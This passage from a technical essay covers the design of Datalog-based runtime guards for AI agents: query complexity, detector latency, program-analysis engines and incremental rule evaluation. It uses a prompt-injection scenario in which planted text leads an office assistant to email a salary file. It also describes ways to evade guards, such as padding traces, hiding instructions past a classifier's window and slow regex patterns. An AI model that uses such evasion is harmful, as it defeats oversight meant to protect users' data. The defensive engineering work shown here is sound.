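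### Comparing argument values

An automaton with a few states is no longer enough when the calls must share argument values. The next rule reports an email whose attachment contains text that the agent copied from a file it had read:

```
passed_on(S) :- read(R, F), copy(K, F, D), send(S, D), R < K, K < S.
```

The read and the copy share the file `F`, and the copy and the email share the document `D`. This query is acyclic, meaning its conditions can be arranged in a tree where the conditions that share any given variable are connected. Here the tree is a chain from the read to the copy to the email.

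Mihalis Yannakakis showed that acyclic queries take polynomial time even in combined complexity, as *Answering Conjunctive Queries with Inequalities* (2014) recounts. His method removes rows that cannot be part of a match. To find an agent that read a file, copied it to a document and emailed the document, the engine discards every copy whose file the agent never read, and then every email whose document has no surviving copy. If an email remains, there is a match. No step produces a table larger than its inputs.

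The same procedure can check the order conditions. For each file, the engine keeps the position of the earliest read, and for each document, the position of the earliest copy that came after such a read. This takes one pass over the trace and one stored row for each file and document.

Now suppose an agent manages accounts for a group of companies, and the policy forbids circular payments:

```
circle(A, B, C) :- pay(A, B), pay(B, C), pay(C, A).
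```

Each pair of conditions shares a variable, so the conditions form a cycle and can't be arranged in a join tree. Removing rows without partners may now leave rows that belong to no match, because a payment can have a partner on each side even when those two partners don't match each other.

Joining two conditions at a time can waste a lot of work here. Suppose that 400 of 800 payments go from different accounts into one central account, and the other 400 go from there to other accounts. Joining the first two conditions yields 400 × 400 = 160,000 rows. The third condition then removes all of them, because no account paid by the central account pays any account that paid into it.

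### How large a join can get

A theorem of Atserias, Grohe and Marx, known as the AGM bound, limits the number of answers that a join can have. Each condition receives a weight such that, for every variable, the weights of the conditions that contain it add up to at least 1. The number of answers is then at most

```
|R1|^w1 × |R2|^w2 × ... × |Rm|^wm
```

where |Ri| is the number of rows that match condition i and wi is its weight. The choice of weights that makes the product smallest gives the bound. For circular payments, a weight of ½ on each condition is enough, since every account variable occurs in two of them. With N payments, there are at most N^(3/2) answers, or 22,627 for the 800 payments above.

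*EmptyHeaded* (2015), which describes a database engine for graphs, shows that this bound is tight with a network in which every node links to every other. If 30 accounts all pay one another, there are 870 payments and 24,360 answers, against a bound of about 25,661. More generally, *Size bounds and query plans for relational joins* (2017) proves that every join query has arbitrarily large databases on which the number of answers grows with the exponent that the best weights give. Some newer join algorithms, starting with NPRR, run in time that matches the bound. They fix one account at a time across all three conditions, so they never build the table of 160,000 rows.

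Acyclic queries can also have many answers. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2024) notes that the AGM bound for a join of two relations on a shared variable is the product of their sizes. If an agent reads one file 400 times and emails it 400 times, a rule that returns every pair of read and email can produce up to 160,000 rows. A guard only has to determine whether the candidate email is in a match, so its rules should return the email's position without the read's.

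Some comparisons between variables can undo the advantage of an acyclic query, but `!=` has a milder effect. Suppose a rule uses `!=` to find a document that passed through a chain of k different agents. If there are exactly k agents, this is the problem of finding a path that visits every agent once, which is NP-complete. However, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give an algorithm for acyclic queries with `!=` whose running time is exponential only in the size of the query and almost linear in the size of the database and the output.

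Acyclic queries that use `<` have been shown to be hard in the parameterized sense, so an algorithm that runs in time f(q) · n^c, where q is the query, n is the size of the data and c is a constant independent of q, very probably does not exist. The difficulty arises because two comparisons can fix a variable's value, just as a shared variable would. If one row contains the limits 3 and 5, an integer strictly between them must be 4. A query can therefore look acyclic while its comparisons link its conditions in a cycle.

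Trace rules often use `<`, but mostly between neighbouring events in a chain, where it doesn't make evaluation harder. *The complexity of acyclic conjunctive queries revisited* defines a class of acyclic queries with restricted comparisons that are as easy to evaluate as acyclic queries without comparisons. A rule is more likely to be hard if it has several narrow time windows between events that are far apart in the chain. For a guard with three or four variables per rule, the exponent in the running time is still moderate, so this hardness matters mainly for long rules, such as program-generated ones.

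A long rule can also be slow to evaluate even when an efficient method exists. A rule that expresses a limit of ten calls with ten ordered variables is a chain, so one pass over the trace can decide it. An engine that instead tries every combination of ten calls in a trace of 800 has about 2.8 × 10^22 to check.

### Detector calls

The cost of a join matters little when a rule also calls a classifier or a language model. Invariant Labs' introductory rule on suspicious email combines an ordered pair of events with the detector `prompt_injection`. A broader version covers every tool output:

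```
raise "Email after a suspected injection" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    prompt_injection(out.content)
    mail is tool:send_email
```

Suppose the last 20 of the 800 calls are emails and each call returns its output before the next one begins. This gives 15,790 pairs of an output and a later email, but the pairs contain only 799 different outputs. The table uses the speeds of two guard models as stand-ins for a fast and a slow detector. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports 26.8 milliseconds per call for PolicyGuard-4B, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports 599.9 milliseconds for a model that writes about 195 tokens per check.

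| When the detector runs | Calls | Fast detector | Slow detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every pair | 15,790 | 7 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| Once for each output | 799 | 21 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Once for each of 40 inbox outputs | 40 | 1 second | 24 seconds |

Comparing the positions in all 15,790 pairs takes milliseconds. An engine should therefore test tool names, order and arguments first, call the detector only on what remains, and store each result. If the detector is a language model that may answer differently each time, storing the results also ensures that every rule in the run gets the same answer about the same text.

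The order of conditions also determines when the agent has to wait. If the engine tests for an email first, a run without emails needs no detector calls. But if the first email comes at call 781, the agent must wait while the engine runs the detector on the 780 earlier outputs. Checking each output on arrival would avoid that wait but add many detector calls whose results no rule uses.

Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* describes the second approach. The proxy evaluates rules on the input while the agent's model generates its reply. It also computes in advance the parts of a rule that depend only on earlier events, so little remains to check when the reply arrives. The company says this often removes the delay on inputs entirely, but the page gives no measurements. The detector still adds delay if it takes longer than the model.

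Rule authors can also choose a faster detector. Invariant Labs' *LLM-as-Guardrail* warns that a rule with a language-model call will be slow and suggests sentence similarity where speed matters, though its example calls GPT-4o on every tool output. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) measured an average of 0.019 seconds for guard models that answer directly. Unlimited reasoning added 170.7% to the time, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%.

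### Measured latencies

Neither the 2024 paper nor the Gateway documentation gives timings for Invariant's engine. Measurements of comparable monitors show how much evaluation time depends on the method. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for simulated robots. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a filter that searches prompts with regular expressions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) timed AdvGuard, which tracks a user's questions over a session to catch attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The hardware and tasks differ, so only large differences between the timings are meaningful.

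| Guard | What it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | String and state matching | 0.00 s per robot task |
| Filter in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | Regular expressions | 0.24 ms per call |
| Sapien | Automaton and argument checks | Under 1 ms per step |
| PolicyGuard-4B | One call to a small model | 26.8 ms per call |
| AdvGuard | Analysis of the session so far | 33 ms per query |
| *VIGIL* | SMT solver | 0.27 s per trace |
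| StepGuard | One call to a model that writes an explanation | 0.6 s per call |
| RoboSafe | Language-model reasoning about every action | 22.81 s per robot task |

The robot study classes both RoboSafe and AgentSpec as rule-based guards, so that label alone does not indicate speed. In the same study, guards that make a single model call per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task.

Even a slow check may take up only a small part of a run's time. StepGuard makes an average of 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, which take 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total time. PolicyGuard-4B takes 26.8 milliseconds, while the agent takes 2.86 seconds to choose and complete an action.

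VIGIL's solver takes 0.27 seconds, but each trace also needs one 4.05-second language-model call to translate the written specification into rules. The paper reports that total time stays stable as traces grow, because the list of tools, arguments and artifacts given to the model stops growing after the first events. Solver time is too small a share of that total for its growth to show much. An ordering rule on an 800-event trace can still produce a formula with 319,600 alternatives, one for each pair of events.

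Tiffany and colleagues found the same division in Sapien. Its language-model checks add 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, although a task averages only 0.6 of them. Writing the policy takes 43 to 100 seconds. Tiffany and colleagues suggest sending simple checks to small classifiers, which would cut the time for each from seconds to tens of milliseconds.

As with FORGE, refusals take more time than rule checks. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, Sapien refuses 2.16 calls per task on average, and each refusal adds 7.2 to 10.7 seconds. A fast rule that raises false alarms can therefore delay the agent more than a slow detector that makes fewer mistakes.

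### Long traces and limits

An agent can lengthen its own trace by accident. In the study of VIGIL, one of NVIDIA's packaged agent skills had no retry limit, and the agent kept submitting new GPU jobs after its evaluations failed. NVIDIA acknowledged this as a real cost concern.

An attacker can deliberately lengthen a trace by planting an instruction to list a folder hundreds of times. Doubling a trace from 800 to 1,600 calls raises the number of ordered triples about eightfold, to 681,387,200. An attacker who controls a document can also fill it with repeated values that make joins large, or with text that is slow to match. Python's regular expressions, which Invariant's `match` uses, can take exponential time on patterns with nested repetition, such as `(a+)+$`.

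Limits on trace length and on the rules bound the time a check takes. Suppose the application ends every run after 2,000 events and the policy has 25 rules. If each rule combines the candidate action with one earlier event, a check tries at most 50,000 combinations. If each rule combines it with two earlier events in order, the maximum is almost 50 million. AgentCore also limits query size by capping the number of temporal policies and the number of operators in each.

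Discarding old events is a riskier way to save time. AdvGuard keeps its latency stable over 1,000 queries by limiting its stored state and discarding old entries. If the office assistant's guard did the same, an attacker could pad the run until the guard discarded the salary read, which would disable `leak` just as a trimmed context does. The guard can safely discard the details if it keeps the position of the earliest sensitive read, which is enough to check every later email.

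If the guard sends only the first 2,000 words of an output to a classifier, an attacker can put a malicious instruction after them. The guard should split long outputs into parts and check each one, or withhold outputs above a certain length from the agent.

A deadline for each check covers whatever the other limits miss, including slow detectors and patterns. When time runs out, the guard has to refuse the action, because otherwise an attacker could get any call through by making the trace long enough. Refusing lets the attacker stall the agent but keeps the salary table inside the company.

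## Datalog engines built for program analysis

The traces that agent guards search are small next to the databases that static analysis produces. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. For a single version of Java's standard library, it yields facts about 1.4 million variables. Analysts needed recursive queries over tables of that size, and program analysis became Datalog's largest use. Most of the known techniques for making recursive rules fast come from engines built for program analysis.

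### Points-to rules and taint rules

Suppose a web application builds database commands from text that visitors type. To find out whether that text can reach the database, an analyser has to know which variables may refer to it. Points-to analysis computes the objects each variable may refer to. The results depend on which methods the program calls, and in Java the method that a call runs depends on the object it is called on. In *Using Datalog for Fast and Easy Program Analysis*, Smaragdakis and Bravenboer attribute all the complexity of program analysis to this kind of mutual recursion. A hand-written analyser has to revisit its results in a suitable order, whereas a Datalog engine repeats the rules until they produce no new results.

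The core of the analysis takes four rules, adapted here from *Context-Sensitive Program Analysis as Database Queries* (Lam, Whaley and colleagues, 2005). The taint rules for agent runs follow them:

```
points(V, H) :- new(V, H).
points(V, H) :- assign(V, W), points(W, H).
field(G, F, H) :- store(V, F, W), points(V, G), points(W, H).
points(V, H) :- load(V, W, F), points(W, G), field(G, F, H).
```

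tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- edge(D, E), tainted(D).
```

`new(V, H)` means that the code creates object `H` and puts it in variable `V`. `assign` stands for the statement `V = W`, `store` for `V.F = W` and `load` for `V = W.F`. Like the taint rules, the first two points-to rules consist of a starting fact and a step that passes it along an edge. The other two follow an object that the program stores in a field of another object and later loads.

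Agents do the same with files. In FORGE, a note that an agent saves and later reads carries no taint unless the wrappers connect the write to the read. Two rules modelled on `field` can make the connection:

```
stained(F, P) :- write(P, F), tainted(P).
tainted(E) :- read_result(E, F), stained(F, P), P < E.
```

The points-to rules have no counterpart to `P < E` because they ignore the order of statements. The analysis by Lam and colleagues would therefore report a visitor's text reaching the database even if the program ran the command before it read the text. A trace records the order, and a guard can use it to avoid such false alarms.

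### Semi-naive evaluation

An engine that applies every rule to every fact in each round derives the same facts again and again. Semi-naive evaluation avoids this by requiring each match to use at least one fact that was new in the previous round. An example is FORGE's two rules for `depends`, which copy every edge and then extend existing dependencies by one edge, applied to a chain of five events with edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5.

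The first round turns the four edges into four `depends` facts. In the second, the recursive rule derives `depends(3, 1)`, `depends(4, 2)` and `depends(5, 3)`. In the third, a naive engine joins all seven facts with the edges and derives those three again, along with two new facts, `depends(4, 1)` and `depends(5, 2)`. A semi-naive engine joins only the three newest facts with the edges and derives only the two new ones.

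| Round | Facts known before it | Matches, all facts | Matches, new facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Semi-naive evaluation can skip matches that use only older facts without losing results, because the engine has already found them. In a chain of 800 events, the recursive rule has 318,801 matches under semi-naive evaluation and 170,027,200 under naive evaluation. The fourth points-to rule has two recursive conditions, so the engine joins the new `points` facts with all the `field` facts and the new `field` facts with all the `points` facts.

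Whaley, Avots and colleagues report in *Using Datalog with Binary Decision Diagrams for Program Analysis* that writing this bookkeeping by hand was tedious and error-prone. They were still finding bugs in their hand-written analyses weeks after finishing them.

### Precision and the number of contexts

The four points-to rules are imprecise in a way that also affects agents. Lam and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the text held by the object it receives. The program calls it once on an object holding a harmless query and once on an object holding a command to delete a table, but executes only the first result. Because the rules treat the method's parameter as one variable that may refer to either object, they report that the program might delete the table.

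A context-sensitive analysis avoids the false alarm by analyzing a separate copy of the method for each chain of calls that leads to it. But Lam and colleagues found more than 10^14 such chains in typical large Java applications, far too many to list.

The engine bddbddb stores relations as binary decision diagrams. It numbers every value and writes each row as a string of bits, so a relation becomes a yes-or-no function of those bits. The diagram stores identical parts of the function only once. Copies of a method have nearly identical rows, so they can share much of the diagram, and the work a join takes depends on the size of the diagram instead of the number of rows. The order in which a diagram tests the bits can determine whether an analysis finishes or runs out of memory. There are 545,835 possible arrangements of the bits of eight columns, so bddbddb times selected ones and learns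 which work well.

In 2005 tests by Whaley and colleagues, a context-sensitive Java analysis took 33 lines of Datalog, compared with 3,451 lines for their hand-tuned version. On the largest program, the Datalog version ran in 858 seconds and the hand-tuned version in 1,219. For a simpler analysis without contexts, the Datalog version ran in about half the time of the hand-written one.

Doop, the Java analysis framework that Smaragdakis and Bravenboer introduced in 2009, returned to storing relations in ordinary tables instead of binary decision diagrams. They found that much of the data was redundant and removed it with two small changes to the rules, one of which ignores contexts for code that runs once when a class loads. After that, tables were much faster than diagrams. On one analysis, Doop was more than 15 times faster than Paddle, the leading framework of the time, with identical results.

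An agent's conversation is like the shared method parameter because it mixes what the agent has read for different tasks. Giving each task its own sub-agent, as with the payroll and customer-service agents described earlier, has the same effect as copying the method, but requires extra model calls. Program analysts have learned to separate contexts only where it is worthwhile. *An efficient tunable selective points-to analysis for large codebases* presents an analysis that chooses the depth of context for each place in the code that creates an object. On OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, this cut running time by 27% and memory by 18%. An agent application could similarly use separate sub-agents only for tasks that read confidential data.

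### Indexes, join orders and compiled rules

Much of Doop's speed came from indexes that its developers added by hand. An index keeps a table sorted by certain columns, so the engine can look up matching rows without scanning the whole table. Without such optimization, Doop's analyses typically ran more than 1,000 times slower.

Soufflé chooses its indexes automatically. Suppose an agent policy looks up the `argument(P, Path, Value)` relation in three ways: by position, by position and path together, and by value. An index sorted by position and then path serves the first two lookups, so two indexes are enough, and each new row requires two index updates instead of three. *Soufflé* (Jordan, Scholz and Subotić, 2016) describes an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient set of indexes in polynomial time, which matters when a large analysis needs hundreds of lookups.

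Soufflé then compiles the rules to native code. It writes out semi-naive evaluation for the particular rules as nested loops, translates these into C++ and builds a program that does nothing but run that analysis. Jordan and colleagues timed it on Java's standard library:

| Engine | Points-to without contexts | Points-to with contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé, 8 cores | 35 seconds | 6 hours 44 minutes |
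| bddbddb | 30 minutes | Unfinished after 18 hours |
| Engine based on SQLite | 6 hours 20 minutes | Unfinished after 18 hours |
| µZ | Unfinished after 18 hours | Unfinished after 18 hours |

Even if using eight cores made Soufflé eight times faster, it would still be more than six times as fast as bddbddb on the simpler analysis when run on one core. The precise analysis needed 206 gigabytes of memory.

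Join order can matter as much as compilation. *FlowLog* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the rule for loading a field. A bad order first joins `points` with `field`, which pairs every variable with everything stored in the objects it refers to, whether or not the code ever reads it. On one Java program, that join turned 8.36 million rows into 403 million. Starting from the loads in the code instead cut the running time on that program from 6.5 to 2.2 seconds, and on another from 220 to 9.8 seconds. A guard can do the equivalent by starting every rule from the candidate action, which is a single row.

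### The engines in 2025 and 2026

Developers of newer engines now try to outperform Soufflé. FlowLog accepts programs in Soufflé's notation and runs them on a library for processing streams of changes. In the 2026 tests, it was the fastest of four engines on all 24 benchmarks with 32 threads. Its median speedup over Soufflé was 3.9-fold on Doop's points-to analysis and 5.9-fold on Polonius, which checks memory use in Rust. On the Doop workloads, it used about twice as much memory as Soufflé. An earlier paper, *FlowLog* (2025), includes a workload on which Soufflé was faster, taking 67.8 seconds to FlowLog's 112.

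On complex program analyses, *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs* (2026) reports speedups of 3 to 51 times over CPU engines on similarly priced hardware. Like NPRR, its engine fixes one variable at a time across all conditions.

A general-purpose database can also outperform a dedicated Datalog engine on some program analyses. *Compiling Linear Datalog to SQL for Program Analysis* (Shaikhha, Herlihy and Ngo, 2026) translates linear Datalog rules, which have at most one recursive condition each, into recursive SQL. With eight threads, the database Umbra was on average 5.46 times faster than Soufflé, but DuckDB ran at 0.68 times Soufflé's speed. The five test analyses are simplified, and the points-to analysis computes object fields in advance because the usual rules for them are not linear.

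Taint rules are linear, so an application that already logs its events in an SQL database could evaluate them there. The `stained` rules are also linear, but they make two relations depend on each other. Of the SQL engines in the study, only MariaDB supports this mutual recursion directly. For the others, the translation nests one relation inside the definition of the other.

### Libraries of sources and sinks

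Lam and colleagues observed that many web vulnerabilities are one problem with different lists. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, a sink is an operation that such data must not reach, and other rules describe how data moves between them. An agent policy can have the same structure:

```
flow(R, S) :- source(R, K), sink(S, K), depends(S, R).
source(P, secret) :- sensitive_read(P).
source(P, untrusted) :- output(P, C, _), call(C, fetch_page).
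sink(S, secret) :- outside_send(S, _).
sink(S, untrusted) :- call(S, run_code).
```

A company that adds a tool writes one more `source` or `sink` line and leaves `flow` alone.

CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's security scans, has taken this approach furthest. Its query language, QL, lets users group conditions into classes and build libraries from them. A class is a logical property, such as "an expression whose value the program discards", and a subclass adds conditions to it (Avgustinov, de Moor and colleagues, *QL*, 2016). CodeQL compiles a query into a variant of Datalog and evaluates it bottom-up over a database extracted from the source code (GitHub, *Evaluation of QL programs*). Avgustinov and colleagues reported in 2016 that their analyses scaled to millions of lines of code.

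CodeQL's default suite had 497 security queries by July 2026, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)*. In March 2026, GitHub reported on a change that reuses a stored database and extracts only the new code. Across more than 100,000 repositories, scans that had taken over seven minutes sped up by an average of 70% for Python and JavaScript, but only 8% for C#.

Corrections to a shared library reach the queries that use it, just as mistakes do. Some CodeQL queries treat a check on who triggered an automated build as protection. Until September 2026, they did so even when the event left that information blank. GitHub corrected the shared definition, and queries that use it may now raise more alerts. The wrong argument name in NOMOS's Slack rule was a similar error, but fixing that rule would not fix anyone else's, because agent policies have no common library.

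The existing libraries also need changes to work for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that agents need different taint sources from web applications, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and arguments written by the model. *Agent Audit* (March 2026) found that CodeQL and two other general analysers did not treat model output as a source of taint. In July 2026, GitHub announced a query for untrusted user input that reaches a model's system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. That query would not cover the planted text in vendor.txt, because the text reaches the office assistant as a tool output.

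Program analysts also test engines against one another. Shaikhha and colleagues compared the output of every analysis with Soufflé's, and the FlowLog team checked that all its engines gave the same results. These tests matter because Datalog engines can have bugs that make them miss results, which Mansur's doctoral dissertation develops methods for finding. In a guard, one missing `deny` row is enough to let a forbidden email go out. Running a policy over old traces on two engines would expose some of these bugs, but not a rule that is wrong in both.

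### One large run or many small checks

Analysis engines usually run once over millions of facts, while a guard needs an answer before every action, over at most a few thousand facts. Published speedups are therefore of little use for predicting how fast a guard will run. FlowLog's timings leave out compilation, which is harmless because a policy needs compiling only when it changes. The GPU study also leaves out the time Soufflé takes to load its facts. A guard that reloaded the trace at every check could spend more time loading it than evaluating the rules, so guards have to keep the facts in memory.

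Extra processors don't help much either. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that Soufflé and two other engines ran barely faster with 32 threads than with one on the Polonius workload, because each round does so little work that coordinating the threads takes more time than it saves. Rounds in an agent check do even less work. Soufflé can still be fast enough for a guard, since FORGE uses it to make decisions in under a millisecond.

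False alarms also do more harm in a guard, where a mistaken refusal interrupts the agent's task, than in CodeQL, where a developer can read and dismiss the alert. An imprecise rule that is useful in an overnight scan may therefore be unusable as a check before every call.

### Checking an agent's architecture before it runs

Batch engines are a natural fit for checking the design of an agent system before deployment. The April 2026 post *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* represents agents, tools and data stores as nodes in a graph and looks for paths on which nothing enforces a check. For example, a support agent that reads a web form might pass work to an accounts agent, which can reach the customer database in two ways:

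```
edge(web_form, support).     edge(support, accounts).
edge(accounts, operations).  edge(operations, customer_db).
edge(accounts, reviewer).    edge(reviewer, customer_db).
verified(reviewer).

unchecked(A, B) :- edge(A, B), not verified(B).
unchecked(A, C) :- edge(A, B), not verified(B), unchecked(B, C).
```

The rules derive `unchecked(web_form, customer_db)` because the route through `operations` avoids the reviewer. If the company removes the edge from `operations` to the database, the rules no longer derive this fact. Jordan and colleagues used nearly the same rule in 2016 to find code that can run without first passing a security check.

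The post estimates that a system of five agents, with about 20 nodes and 35 edges, has well over a hundred paths from the entry point to sensitive resources, and that doubling the number of agents raises this to thousands. The rules derive pairs of nodes rather than listing paths, and there are at most 400 pairs among 20 nodes and 1,600 among 40.

The same two rules can find runaway loops. If `verified` marks the steps that enforce a retry limit, `unchecked(A, A)` finds every cycle without such a step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches agent code for this fault, specifically feedback paths that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective bound.

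The results depend on the accuracy of the graph, and a hand-drawn graph may omit a connection that exists in the code. *ACaM* (2026) therefore builds its graph from the agent's source code and disregards the tools' own descriptions. Ordinary static analysis traces the data. A language model makes only the remaining judgments and cannot weaken anything the analysis has established. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) collected 67 real agent repositories, containing 37,542 source files, for testing this kind of analysis tool.

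A path in the graph does not mean an agent will take it, and the post recommends separate tests of how agents behave under attack. The `verified` mark is also coarse, because a reviewer's approval of Dana's address counts as a check on every path through that step, including one that ends in an email to Pat. An architecture check of the office assistant has the same limit as Agentproof. The assistant needs both file access and email, so every scan would flag the route from salaries.csv to an outside address.

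## Updating answers as a run grows

A guard evaluates its rules before every action, whereas a check of an agent's design runs once per release. The trace has usually gained only a few rows since the guard's last check, so evaluating the rules from scratch repeats nearly all of the work.

The `leak` rule pairs a sensitive read with a later email to an outsider. If an engine tries every pair again after each call, it examines k(k − 1)/2 pairs after the k-th call, which adds up to 801 × 800 × 799 / 6 = 85,333,200 pairs over a run of 800 tool calls. If it pairs each new call only with earlier ones, it examines 0 + 1 + ... + 799 = 319,600. The first method examines 267 times as many pairs here, and the ratio grows with the run because it is (n + 1)/3 for n calls.

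### The delta rule

Let R be the sensitive reads already in the database and S the outside emails, and let ΔR and ΔS be the rows that the latest event adds. The updated answer joins R and ΔR with S and ΔS, which gives four parts:

```
R  joined with S     old reads, old emails: already computed
ΔR joined with S     new reads, old emails
R  joined with ΔS    old reads, new emails
ΔR joined with ΔS    new reads, new emails
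```

The rule requires the read to come before the email. In an append-only trace, a new read comes after every old email, and a single event can't come before itself. Only the old reads and new emails are left:

```
new_leak(R, S) :- sensitive_read(R), new_outside_send(S, A), R < S.
```

A new read therefore requires only storing its row. Similarly, the approval query looks up each new email's recipient among the earlier approvals, and a new approval cannot change the verdict on an old email.

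The taint rules are recursive, but they simplify even further:

```
new_tainted(E) :- new_event(E), untrusted(E).
new_tainted(E) :- new_event(E), edge(D, E), tainted(D).
```

Every new edge ends at the new event, so the marks on older events are already final. When event 8 arrives in the office assistant's run, the engine checks the event's direct predecessors, finds a mark on event 7 and marks event 8, without tracing the path back to the vendor's text at event 3. This is semi-naive evaluation applied across events instead of rounds. If every event depends on all earlier ones, the method again cuts the work over 800 events by a factor of 267.

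An edge from the log may also arrive late and point to an event that already has successors. The engine then marks that event, if necessary, and passes the mark forward to any successors that lack it.

### When derived facts have to go

So far, new events have only added answers, but the engine must sometimes withdraw them too. With negation, for example, the `unconfirmed` violation disappears once the agent confirms delivery. Similarly, a fact that permits transfers while the total is under $5,000 must be withdrawn when the total reaches the limit. Answers may also need to be withdrawn when a company corrects an input fact or a user rewinds a conversation.

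Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, gave two algorithms for this, counting and delete-and-rederive. Delegated permission to read vendor.txt makes a small example, with `checker` as another sub-agent:

```
may_read(ann).
may_read(Y) :- may_read(X), grants(X, Y).

grants(ann, assistant).    grants(assistant, reader).
grants(reader, checker).   grants(ann, checker).
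```

The counting algorithm stores how many ways the rules derive each fact, and removes a fact when its count falls to zero. This gives the right result if, for example, Ann withdraws her grant to the assistant. The assistant's count falls from 1 to 0, which removes the only support for `reader`. The count for `checker` falls from 2 to 1, so it keeps its permission through Ann's own grant.

Now suppose that `reader` had also signed a grant back to the assistant before Ann's withdrawal:

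| Agent | Count before | Count after | Should it keep access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| assistant | 2 | 1 | No |
| reader | 1 | 1 | No |
| checker | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The assistant and `reader` now support each other, but no chain of grants connects them to Ann. In *Incremental Materialisation and its Relationship to Stream Reasoning*, Motik (2015) therefore limits the basic counting algorithm to non-recursive rules and calls its extension to recursion rather complex.

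Delete-and-rederive handles the circle by deleting too much and then repairing the result:

1. It deletes every fact with a derivation that used the withdrawn grant, directly or through other deleted facts. The assistant, `reader` and `checker` all lose access.
2. It restores each deleted fact that the remaining facts still derive. Only `checker` qualifies, through Ann's grant.
3. It applies the rules to whatever it restored. `checker` has granted nothing to anyone, so the process ends.

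The running time of delete-and-rederive depends on how much it deletes unnecessarily. Suppose events 3 and 5 of an 800-event conversation both hold untrusted text, every event depends on all earlier ones, and the company reclassifies event 3 as trusted. Delete-and-rederive removes the untrusted mark from all 798 events from position 3 onwards, then restores it to 796 of them. Counting removes the mark from events 3 and 4 and lowers the support counts of the rest. Counting is safe here despite the recursion, because edges in an event graph only run forward in time, so no mark can support itself, even indirectly.

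With stratified negation, the engine updates one layer at a time. Adding a fact to a negated relation can remove facts from the layer above, as the confirmation does, and removing a fact from the relation can add facts to that layer.

If Ann rewinds the conversation to her first message and starts again, the model can no longer see the salary table, but any email it sent has still gone out. An application should therefore keep the old events in the log, append the new ones, and give the new ones edges only from events that the model can still see. The taint rules then treat the new branch as clean, while the spending total still includes every transfer. Rules that use an event's position in the log instead of edges need a column that records its branch.

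### Changes with signs

Differential dataflow, the programming model behind several Datalog engines, handles insertions and deletions the same way. Each row carries the data, a time and a signed number of copies, as in an example from the 2025 FlowLog paper. A join multiplies these numbers, so 4 copies of one row and 3 copies of a matching row give 12 copies of the result. Adding 2 more copies of the first row makes the join output a change of +6, and deleting them makes it output −6.

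For recursive rules, the time has two parts, the version of the input and the round of evaluation. In the circular example, the engine records these changes:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original grants | + assistant, + checker | + reader |
| After Ann's withdrawal | − assistant | − reader |

The round numbers prevent circular support. `reader` got access in round 2 because the assistant had it in round 1, so `reader`'s access can't be the reason for the assistant's. When the assistant loses access, `reader` loses it too.

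Differential Datalog, by Ryzhyk and Budiu, compiles Datalog rules into a library that accepts changes to the input relations and returns the resulting changes to the output relations. Programmers don't have to write the code that handles these changes.

*DBSP* (Budiu and Ryzhyk, 2022) generalises the idea to a small language for computations over streams. An incremental query could add up all the changes so far, run the original query on the result and subtract the previous answer. That is correct but wasteful, so the paper's algorithm makes each operator inside the query incremental. A filter needs no stored state, because the change in its output is the filtered change in its input. A join becomes the sum of the three delta parts above. The method also covers aggregation and recursion, including non-monotone recursion.

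Updating results incrementally can be much faster than recomputing them. Yu and colleagues used FlowLog's incremental mode on a program analysis with almost five million derived rows. When they deleted one input fact, the engine removed the single row that depended on it in about 7 milliseconds, while recomputing everything took 2.23 seconds. A deletion that affected more rows would take longer.

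Updating answers incrementally takes more memory because every operator has to keep its state between updates. In separate benchmarks on program analyses, Differential Datalog's peak memory use was a median of about 6.3 times FlowLog's. FlowLog saves memory by sharing indexes among rules and by filtering rows before joining them.

### Why append-only traces are easier

Abo Khamis, Kara and colleagues (2023), in *Insert-Only versus Insert-Delete in Dynamic Query Evaluation*, compare the cost of maintaining joins with and without deletions. Their times are averages over a whole sequence of updates to a database of n rows, and they ignore constant and logarithmic factors:

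| Join | Per insert, no deletions | Per update, with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three conditions, like the read, copy and email rule | Constant | √n |
| Triangle, like the circular payments rule | √n | √n |
| Four conditions, each on a different three of four variables | Cube root of n | √n |

After each update, the method can also list the answers, or only the changes to them, with a constant delay between items. If a standard conjecture about matrix-vector multiplication holds, the times for the chain with deletions and for all the joins in the last column are the best possible.

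Deletions make answers harder to maintain because each row then has a lifespan, and a match lasts only while all its rows exist. Abo Khamis and colleagues prove that maintaining a join under deletions is about as hard as a single evaluation of a larger join with extra variables for the lifespans. Without deletions, updating the answer after every one of N inserts takes total time that grows no faster than their bound for evaluating the join once at the end.

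An agent's trace can stay insert-only if the guard records refusals as facts. Rules about earlier events then give stable verdicts. The main exceptions are staff lists and time windows, because people leave and transfers expire. The theorems don't cover recursion, negation or comparisons such as `R < S`, so they apply to only part of a typical policy. At benchmark lengths the gap is small anyway, since the square root of 800 is about 28.

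### What a guard can forget

An append-only trace keeps growing, but a guard doesn't need all of it in memory. What it needs depends on the policy:

| Policy | What the guard has to remember |
|---|---|
| No outside email after a sensitive read | Whether a sensitive read has occurred |
| Every recipient needs an earlier approval | The set of approved addresses |
| No publishing if an edit has happened since the last scan | One yes-or-no value |
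| At most $5,000 in any 24 hours | The time and amount of each transfer in the last 24 hours |
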